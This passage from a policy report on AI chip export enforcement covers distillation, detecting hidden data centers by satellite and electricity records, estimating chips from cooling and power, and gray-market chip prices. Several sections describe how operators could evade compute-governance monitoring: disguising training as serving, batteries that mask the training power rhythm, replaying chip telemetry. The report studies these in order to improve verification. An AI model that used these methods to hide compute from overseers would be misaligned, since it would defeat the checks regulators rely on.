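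Distillation also affects the argument because it reduces the computation needed for a given level of ability. The student model benefits from the computation used to train its teacher, but the formula includes only the student's own training. Distilling a rival's model may violate the rival's terms of service, but it doesn't break a chip rule.

Distillation also includes the ordinary practice of a developer using its own models as teachers. DeepSeek did this when it merged its specialist models into V4, and all the teachers were its own. A developer that reports using distillation in a technical report is therefore not necessarily admitting that it copied an American model.

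The White House made both accusations against Moonshot, and both may be true. But each makes the other less necessary to explain K3's performance. The more Moonshot learned from Fable, the less computing power it needed to reach the same level, and the weaker K3's performance is as evidence of extra chips.

Better methods have the same effect. DeepSeek trained the smaller version of V4, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 32 trillion tokens. That took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter fewer than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, before the final stages of training, it beat V3.2, an updated version of V3, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training methods. An analyst who assumed that the better model took more computation to train would have been wrong.

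### How much a strong model should change a regulator's mind

A strong model has so many other possible explanations that its likelihood ratio as evidence of smuggled chips is low. Suppose that 90% of leading Chinese developers with smuggled chips would produce a model as good as V4, and that 60% of those without them would too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5. If a regulator had thought it equally likely that a developer did or didn't have smuggled chips, the model would raise the probability from 50% to 60%. These percentages are illustrative, but I doubt the true ratio for a model like V4 is much higher. Since smuggled chips may supply about a third of China's AI computing power, a regulator should have suspected any leading developer before the model came out.

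The signal would be more useful if a model took far more computation to train. At V3's efficiency, 10^27 operations would occupy about 340,000 H100e for 100 days. That is more computing power than all the H20s that Chinese buyers imported before April 2025. A developer that had done that much training would have to account for a very large number of chips, and its purchases and rentals would be easier to check. But the regulator would first need reliable evidence of the amount of computation, which good test scores alone wouldn't provide.

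Even if the regulator established that a model needed forbidden chips, it would still have to find out who broke the rule. In The Information's account of K3, two other Chinese companies owned the Blackwells and Moonshot was their customer. Someone else may have exported the chips before either company bought them.

### Why a released chip is better evidence

Investigators can learn much more from a finished chip than from a finished model. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Since 2020, US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei without a license. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's accelerator. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

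Chips made in different factories have different physical structures, which specialists can recognize under a microscope. A teardown of Huawei's accelerator revealed structures characteristic of TSMC's chips, which Huawei's skill as a designer couldn't explain. This was very strong evidence that TSMC had made the processor, although it didn't show how Huawei had got it or how many more there were.

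A model consists of numbers that anyone can copy to another machine, so the fact that CAISI ran V4 on H200s and B200s doesn't mean that DeepSeek trained it on them. Chips do differ slightly in their arithmetic. While training V3, for instance, DeepSeek found that H800s kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit results, and it changed its software to work around the problem. Repeating part of a training run on several kinds of chip might therefore show which kind matched the original. But this would require the developer's data, software and intermediate versions of the model, and a developer that had used smuggled chips would be unlikely to hand them over.

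## Can a hidden data center be found from outside?

Anyone can copy a finished model to another computer, but the chips that trained it need a building with a lot of power and cooling. Researchers can usually find that building from space if it draws at least 10 megawatts (MW), roughly what 10,000 H100s need, and nobody has tried to hide it. The smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and a determined operator might be able to hide one that draws much more than 10 MW.

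Much evasion doesn't involve a hidden data center. A Chinese company can install smuggled chips in a known data center because US inspectors can't go in. Searching for hidden sites matters more where an unregistered site would itself break the rules, as it would under some proposed treaties. It also matters for the November rule on rentals, since a regulator can't ask who is renting chips in a data center it doesn't know about.

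### What a satellite can see

Accelerators turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center that draws 10 MW has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat. The cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, and from above it looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists it as one of three features that together distinguish modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories. The other two are rows of backup generators, usually diesel, along the building and a substation, which converts high-voltage electricity to a usable level. In the United States the substation is typically an open gray yard full of metal frames and cables, but in China it is often indoors.

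The great advantage of satellites is that they can photograph a country without its consent. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers ten meters, sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, photographing all of China once would cost more than $140 million, over twice BIS's annual budget for export enforcement.

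Analysts usually start with a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings on it, which matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. Where local governments publish their records, permits for a data center's diesel generators can provide an exact address and sometimes the building plans.

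Some data centers lack the usual visible features. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

### Checking a known site

Images are more dependable for checking claims about a site whose location is public. In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati company, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from the day before confirmed this by showing disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On April 21, 2025, the company said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steel frame seemed to be nearing completion only in August. The Federation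 of American Scientists concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

According to the Federation, photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35 temporary gas turbines at the AI company xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. This exceeded the legal limit, as the authorities had offered permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

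In both cases the analysts knew where to look. The Federation considers visible-light images poorly suited to finding data centers at unknown locations, because even a very large data hall can look like any other industrial building. The turbine limit was also unusually easy to check because turbines, unlike chips, stand outdoors and can be counted from above.

### Heat and electricity

A visible-light image shows what a company has built but may not show whether the equipment is running. Thermal images, which record heat, can help. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data center has started operating. But drones need access to the airspace, so they aren't much use over a country that objects.

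Thermal satellites avoid that problem but show less detail. In March 2026 the imaging company SatVu launched one with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation thinks the satellite could probably detect heat from data halls, chillers and substations, but leaves testing this to future research. Other industrial buildings also give off a lot of heat, so a warm roof would be only partial evidence of a data center.

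Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites, if the power company or the government will share them. A data center stands out more for how steadily it draws power than for how much it draws. Parshall measures this steadiness with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. A typical business is busy by day and closed at night, so its load factor is about 0.5. A cluster that trains a model day and night has a load factor close to 1. The operator could make the cluster look more normal by running it half the time, but that would halve its output.

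Few buildings are that steady. In one collection of meter data, only 6 of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts (kW) had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. At that rate, about 3,700 of the roughly 492,000 US commercial buildings of that size would look suspicious. In a computer model of the country's buildings, fewer than ten would. The collection isn't a representative sample and the model may leave out odd buildings, but inspectors could visit even 3,700 sites, since the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

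Power companies have searched for hidden electricity use before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power flowing into each part of its network with the total on customers' meters in that part, and looked for thieves where the two didn't match. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each growing site drew 20 to 40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. An evader who pays for electricity would leave a steady load on the meter instead of a mismatch.

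A US regulator could probably get such records for a site in Texas, and perhaps for one in Malaysia if the government there wanted to help. It is very unlikely to get them from China.

### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes with ordinary American buildings.

| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling | How common the cooling is on US commercial buildings |
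|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings over 18,500 square meters, 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of any kind: 3% |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% |

The 10,000 H100e site would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but its cooling equipment would look like that of a much bigger one. Koopmanschap and Barten reasonably call this combination anomalous, although the percentages alone don't show it. The US has nearly six million commercial buildings, so 3% of the smaller ones is more than 170,000, and most of those presumably have a modest unit on the roof. A tall array of towers on the ground beside a small building stands out.

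A site of 1,000 H100e can be cooled with only air-cooled chillers, long boxes that are also used at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices. The site looks ordinary from above, even though it exceeds the roughly 760 H100s at which the November rule applies. A site of 100 H100e needs only a few outdoor cooling units like those on nearly half of commercial buildings, so a satellite image is useless for finding it.

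Where a government can get detailed meter data, electricity records probably work for much smaller data centers than satellite images do. Koopmanschap and Barten think electricity records fail in the same way as satellite images, because a steady 100 kW load would blend in with millions of mid-size US customers that run refrigerators, telephone equipment or other machines around the clock. Parshall's figures make this doubtful, since only about 943,000 US commercial buildings average even 25 kW, and very few of the larger ones are as steady as a training cluster.

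### The test behind the 10 MW threshold

The 10 MW threshold for satellite images has had very little testing. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, released a program designed to recognize data centers from above. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center over 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say where the images came from, how many large data centers the sample included, or how often the program labeled other buildings as data centers.

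The missing numbers matter because a score on a few sites is weak evidence of a program's true detection rate. A program that recognizes only 86% of large sites, for example, would still get 20 out of 20 right about one time in 20. The misses are just as hard to interpret, since a program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start failing at 4 MW or at 9. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that a more thorough search might find smaller sites. Cooling towers become economical somewhere between 5 and 10 MW, which is a better reason to believe in a threshold of roughly this size.

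### False alarms

Suppose a program finds every data center above 10 MW but also wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. If it searches one million buildings, it will wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and warned that this was probably an undercount. Even if all of them were among the million buildings, they would make up only 3% to 12% of the buildings the program flagged. Most of the alarms would be false despite the program's excellent likelihood ratio of 100, because data centers are so rare.

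A second look at the images would remove many of the mistakes. At five minutes each, one person could check images of 10,000 buildings in about five months, which costs very little by the standards of arms control. Warehouses would be fairly easy to rule out because they have loading bays and little cooling.

Cryptocurrency mines would be much harder to tell apart from AI data centers, since they too are buildings full of specialized computers that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, or 75 MW on average. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records, which they regard as independent. This would help with a smelter, which draws steady power but looks different from above. A cryptocurrency mine would probably resemble a data center in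 both the images and the records, so somebody would have to visit it or find its permits.

Most of the real data centers on the list would also be legitimate. Under a treaty that required registration, inspectors could cross off the registered sites and visit the others. That wouldn't work for export controls, because smuggled chips may be in a data center that operates openly.

### What Epoch AI has located

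Epoch AI runs the largest public effort of this kind for AI data centers, among those Koopmanschap and Barten discuss. It estimates that the sites in its database held 46% of the world's AI computing power as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the located sites housed 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Part of the difference may come from measuring computing power instead of counting chips, because Epoch AI focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, which tend to have newer, more powerful chips.

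The 46% figure is a poor guide to how well anyone could find a hidden data center. Epoch AI learns of most data centers from company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media, so its list consists largely of sites whose owners were happy to have them known. The 96 data centers on the list also average about 157 MW of IT power (power for the computing equipment alone), for a total of 15.1 gigawatts. That average is far above the 10 MW at which detection is supposed to become difficult.

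The other 54% is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI mainly covers the United States and says that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Some of the missing sites may be easy to see but not yet documented.

DayOne's Nusajaya data center in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is the largest site outside the United States on Epoch AI's published list, with 473 MW of IT power. Its location is already known, but overhead photographs won't show whether Chinese companies are renting more of its chips than the November rule allows.

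### When the operator is hiding

The size thresholds so far assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. An operator can try to remove the signs that searchers look for or to place them where they seem normal. For example, it might generate its own electricity so that no utility has a record of it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if operators make such efforts, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe this range as very uncertain.

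*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a more optimistic estimate. It suggests intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100e. This is a judgment rather than a test result, and outsiders can't check it because intelligence services don't publish what they can find.

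Larger clusters are harder to hide because fewer places can serve as cover. Parshall considers a cluster hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger user, and assumes the extra load will go unnoticed only if that user draws at least five times as much power as the cluster. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would average about 32 MW, and only around fifty industrial sites in the United States are big enough to hide it, so inspectors could visit them all. The calculation leaves out clusters that generate their own power and assumes the government can send inspectors anywhere. In a country that refuses inspections, Koopmanschap and Barten's caution seems more appropriate.

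Hidden data centers are hard to find, which is one reason to trace the chips instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this approach, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a single training run over many data centers, none of which has to be large.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in 2026 that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about the group's scenario for a US-Chinese agreement, most chips are in giant data centers that would be hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

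This is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion, though it sounds much more hopeful. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 1.5% is about 300,000, enough for three hidden clusters of 100,000 chips or thirty of 10,000. In the scenario, the two countries agree and start tracing chips in the late 2020s. The world will probably have many more chips by then, so the missing 1.5% would be a larger number.

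The 98.5% figure also depends on the United States and China working together, opening their records to each other and allowing auditors into each other's chip factories. A US regulator today has such access only on the American side. Customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips, since they often name a buyer that never meant to keep the chips.

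## What does power draw say about the chips inside a data center?

Outsiders can usually estimate how much power the computers in a data center at a known location can use and, much more roughly, its computing capacity. Neither estimate shows where the chips came from. Power estimates are more useful for checking a company's claims about where its chips are. If the company has bought more chips than its site could run, some of them are probably somewhere else.

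### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI starts with the cooling equipment. Its analysts identify the type of cooling in a satellite image, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas lead from there to the number of chips:

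IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The server overhead covers the memory, networking and ordinary processors that share a server with the accelerators, and the IT overhead covers the remaining computer equipment. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and usually by 1.4 for everyone else.

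The second formula requires knowing which chip is inside. If nobody has disclosed it, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that was running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can make a power estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power draw at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

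Even with the right equipment type, product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the comparison figures it had, such as estimates from a known number of chips. But Epoch AI tuned the model on those same figures after finding larger errors at first, so this isn't an independent test. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW would usually mean a true value between 71 and 140 MW.

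One of the best checks on the model comes from Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, where seven cooling towers serve a single building. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which by a standard conversion removes about 212 MW of heat, almost exactly the model's figure. But Epoch AI lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building at the site, well under half of the towers' capacity. Google may have installed spare cooling, but the permit confirms only the estimate of cooling capacity, which is the first step of the calculation.

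Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, some from direct reports and others from its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Computing capacity per megawatt

Estimating computing capacity from power is much less certain, because newer chips do far more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, last updated in August 2026, lists Meta's site in Utah at 133 MW and 151,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September, lists 237 MW and 199,000 H100e, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100e for 2028. The table adds two larger sites from Epoch AI's overview.

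| Site | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Google Omaha, now | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 840 |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 133 MW | 151,000 H100e | 1,140 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Google Omaha, 2028 (projected) | 395 MW | 904,000 H100e | 2,290 |

By 2028, Omaha would have 2.7 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as it has now. Its individual buildings differ even more. Each adds 79 MW, but the first, which opened in April 2024, added only 40,000 H100e. The third added 111,000 in June 2026, and Epoch AI expects the fifth to add about 400,000. These are all estimates, and the last depends on a guess about which chips Google will install in 2028. Someone who knew only that a building had 79 MW, without knowing when it opened or who owned it, could easily misjudge its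 present capacity by a factor of three.

Even a perfect estimate of capacity wouldn't show whether the chips were legal. An H200 that a Chinese company imported with both governments' permission draws as much power as a smuggled one. The load could also come from Huawei's accelerators or from the H20s that Nvidia sold to China legally. Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700. Since the H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed, a megawatt of H20s provides roughly a quarter as much computing power as a megawatt of H100s.

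Epoch AI gets around this problem by using what it knows about the owner's purchases, which is reasonable for Google or Meta. This doesn't work for smuggled chips, because their buyers try to keep the purchases out of the records. For a data center in Inner Mongolia, the estimate would only reflect the analyst's assumptions about smuggling. The method is also weaker where the owner is unknown. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the Malaysian site has 584,000 H100 equivalents, assuming it holds H100s and B300s, but doesn't identify whose chips they are.

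A regulator can estimate only a rough upper limit on a site's computing capacity from power alone. If B300s are the most efficient chips anyone could plausibly have installed, a site with 10 MW of IT power holds at most about 11,000 H100e at Eagle Mountain's ratio of H100e to IT power.

### Capacity, consumption and useful work

Cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers could use. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, and a new building may use almost nothing for months. Moving fans leave colored smears in satellite images. At Meta's Eagle Mountain data center, a September 2025 image showed smears on only a few cooling fans, so Epoch AI concluded that Meta was still testing the buildings. By May 2026, many fans had smears, and cars were parked at the entrances.

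Thermal images offer another way to tell whether equipment is running. SatVu (2025) published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and says it distinguishes the active parts of the site from the dormant ones. SatVu sells these images, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. A warm chiller also isn't enough to establish how many megawatts the computers are drawing.

An exact measurement of power still wouldn't reveal how much computation the chips had done. The relationship is:

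power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A meter outside the building measures only the total power draw. The operator controls what makes up that total, including the energy per operation, which depends on the chip's voltage, the length of the numbers it processes and even their values. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of computation, each of which could take 2 or 3 units of energy depending on how the chips run it. An inspector has to accept any total up to 300 units of energy. If the operator does the declared work with 200, it can use the other 100 for secret work without exceeding that limit. If the secret work takes only 1 unit of energy per unit of computation, the operator can do another 100 units of computation, provided the chips have time.

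Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, even a perfect power meter couldn't rule out secret work equal to 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the secret work might use shorter numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast. It may be that no real schedule can reach that limit, but they designed one to draw the expected amount of energy, and it hid at least 41%.

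Kimpson and colleagues reduced the limit to 5.9% with more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, but this requires a lot of cooperation from the operator.

### Telling training from serving

Some proposed treaties would restrict large training runs but let developers keep serving their existing models to users. Inspectors would need to know what kind of work the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that classifying this work by power consumption was "likely difficult" if a government was trying to cheat. Experiments in 2026 have been more encouraging, although the best results come from measurements taken very close to the chip.

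In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. Updating mostly moves data in and out of memory, which takes less power than calculating.

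The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as serving. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99% of the recordings. The fourth mixed brief updates to a small set of added parameters into long stretches of serving, and the classifier caught only 48–88% of those recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result may not carry over to new disguises. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

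The chip's own sensors can support a similar test. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected sensor readings from 93 training jobs, including 59 they had disguised as something else. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the resulting classifier averaged about 98% accuracy across 20 types of disguise but only 43% on the hardest. However, because these readings come from the chip itself, an operator who controls the software could replay readings from a permitted job.

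A meter on a whole building's power supply is much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether such a meter could be enough to detect training. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all calculate and then all exchange results, about once a second. Power drops by around 30% during each exchange. Serving a model to users has no such regular rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

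The rhythm of a real training run's power draw drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency often misses the run. Kimpson and colleagues divided each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measured which frequencies stood out in each, and searched for a strong frequency that changed only gradually from one piece to the next. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings without a large training run. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

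Even with a likelihood ratio of about 96, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would set off about three alarms a day at an innocent data center. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over 24 hours, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day. The combined test caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they found, which varies the amount of work in each training step. In a small experiment, a model trained that way needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

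All these recordings of building power were simulated. The training half of the simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the serving half themselves and haven't checked it against a real data center. If real serving is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher. Processing large batches of text overnight, for example, might produce a rhythm like training's. An operator could also hide the training rhythm with batteries that charge and discharge once per training step. They might have an innocent reason to install these batteries, since power companies dislike swings in power draw. However, Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier study of real Microsoft data centers that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and serving.

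### Who could take these measurements

Neither satellite images nor ordinary utility meters can capture a rhythm in power draw that repeats every second. The meters typically record total consumption every 15 minutes or every hour. A power company could probably install a faster meter on its own side of the connection without the operator's help, and a government could order it to. As with electricity records, BIS might be able to arrange this in Malaysia or Thailand but not in China.

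Gargiulo and Kulp's probe has to go inside the server, and they expect that a regulator would also need to keep watch on site. So for now, the most accurate method can be used only where the operator or its government has already agreed to inspections.

Even a good classifier wouldn't help much with the November rule, because a serving cluster can exceed the rule's capacity threshold as easily as a training cluster can.

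### Comparing purchases with the site

When a regulator knows what a company has bought, it can run the calculation in the other direction, working out how much power the chips need and then checking whether the buyer's site can supply it. Export documents give the model and number of chips, which removes the largest source of error. Epoch AI considers estimates of IT power based on a known number of chips more trustworthy than estimates based on cooling.

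Suppose a company has bought 10,000 H100s, which need roughly 10 MW, and its only data center appears to have 3 MW. Even if the site had twice that much power, about 4,000 of the chips couldn't be running there. The comparison is therefore useful even when the estimates are rough, as long as the mismatch is larger than the error.

A regulator who knows only the price of the servers can also estimate how much power they need. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power supports about $26 billion of servers and network equipment, so $1 billion worth needs about 38 MW. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a little-known Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers. The servers would have required over 100 MW, a large share of the few hundred that all of Thailand's data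 centers have together. Epoch AI's cost figure gives a similar estimate of about 96 MW of IT power, or 115 to 135 MW for the whole facility. US prosecutors allege that the buyer couldn't have stored or used all the servers.

US export guidance already treats inadequate power as a warning sign. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 new red flags for exporters. The tenth is a data center that "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips. BIS advises suppliers to ask the data center for a written statement about this, and describes a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor as best practice.

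As written, the red flag applies only to a buyer who won't make the claim. A smuggler can sign a false statement, so the supplier has to check it. A satellite image would often be enough to show that a supposed 50 MW data center is a warehouse with far too little cooling for that load.

BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 MW or more. These sites have enough power to run their chips, and BIS worries that their operators will use the chips to train models for Chinese companies.

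A buyer may have too little power for its chips for innocent reasons. The chips may be in storage while a new data center waits for its grid connection, or the buyer may have spread them over several sites. Megaspeed had 68.4 MW at one Malaysian data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, but it had servers elsewhere too, so that figure can't be compared with everything it imported. A regulator should first ask the buyer for a list of sites and delivery dates. If the buyer names other data centers, their operators can confirm whether the servers are there.

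By contrast, a data center with enough power for the chips is only weak evidence that the buyer is following the rules. A company could install the chips there for the supplier's visit and then ship them to China. The cooling towers would look the same from above, but the electricity bill would fall unless something replaced the chips.

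## What do gray-market prices and rental rates reveal?

Between late 2025 and early December 2026, Chinese dealers' asking price for a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose about fivefold, to around $3 million. The chips had clearly become scarcer relative to demand, but the increase is poor evidence of how many chips smugglers were bringing in, because either falling supply or growing demand can raise prices.

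### Supply, demand and the missing quantity

Enforcement reduces the supply of smuggled servers. When police arrest a broker or customs officers start opening crates, fewer servers get through and the remaining smugglers charge more for the risk, so the price rises and the number sold falls. Growing demand also raises the price, but it increases the number sold, because a higher price makes more smuggling worthwhile. If enforcement and demand increase at the same time, the price rises and the number sold could rise or fall.

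A low premium is just as ambiguous. If a server costs barely more in Shenzhen than in Texas, smugglers may be bringing in so many that they have to compete on price, or Chinese companies may not want it much, perhaps because they can get something else legally. If Beijing let in the 600,000 or so H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November, B300 prices would probably fall even if smuggling didn't change.

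In April, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that the price of a B300 server in China had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million. Suppose smugglers sold 1,000 servers a quarter before the rise and 500 after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per server | 4 million yuan | 7 million yuan | +75% |
| Servers sold | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |
| Total spending | 4 billion yuan | 3.5 billion yuan | −12.5% |

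Smuggling has fallen by half and spending by an eighth, but the price alone doesn't reveal either change. The price would also be 7 million yuan if sales had grown to 1,200 servers and spending had more than doubled.

Economists connect price to quantity through the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises. If the elasticity is constant and nothing else about demand has changed, then:

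new quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity)

The price rise from 4 million to 7 million yuan would cut sales from 1,000 servers to about 570 if the elasticity were 1, or to about 760 if it were 0.5. If demand had also doubled at every price, an elasticity of 1 would give sales of about 1,140, more than before the price rise. A regulator would therefore need to know both the elasticity and the growth in demand, and estimates of either for smuggled servers would be very rough.

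A higher price also makes smuggling more rewarding. Pan and colleagues' sources put the US price of a B300 server at about $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in April. By those figures, the gap between the US and Chinese prices grew from about 0.6 million yuan per server to 3.2 million. In the example, smugglers sell half as many servers, but the total gap nearly triples to 1.6 billion yuan. That amount has to cover their costs and risks as well as their profit.

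*倒卖B300*, an October article in the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), describes restaurant owners, gold sellers and bitcoin miners rushing into the B300 trade as brokers, attracted by the money, though most of them earned nothing.

### Prices from 2024 to December 2026

In September 2024, the Financial Times found that banned chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the US, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Industry sources took this as a hint that the chips were plentiful in China (TrendForce, 2024).

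They were probably right, but rents depend on all the chips already in use, including A100s that Chinese companies had bought before the October 2022 controls. The comparison also used prices from four small providers. Alibaba and ByteDance, which avoided smuggled chips, charged two to four times as much, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. That would be $12 to $24 an hour, which overlaps with the $15 to $32 that Amazon charged.

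Supply still seemed plentiful in 2025. The Financial Times found that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months and that the B200 was widely available, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*.

*Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that by January 2026 resellers were asking about 2.3 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, a 50% premium. Chinese customs was holding US-approved H200s at the border, so the premium reflected Beijing's restrictions as well as Washington's.

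In June the Financial Times reported that the price of the DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the B300 server, had passed 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that the US also bars from export to China, had risen from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 since January, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. A100 servers had gone from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. According to James, the newspaper also found that renting chips in China now cost at least as much as in the US, so the discount of 2024 had disappeared.

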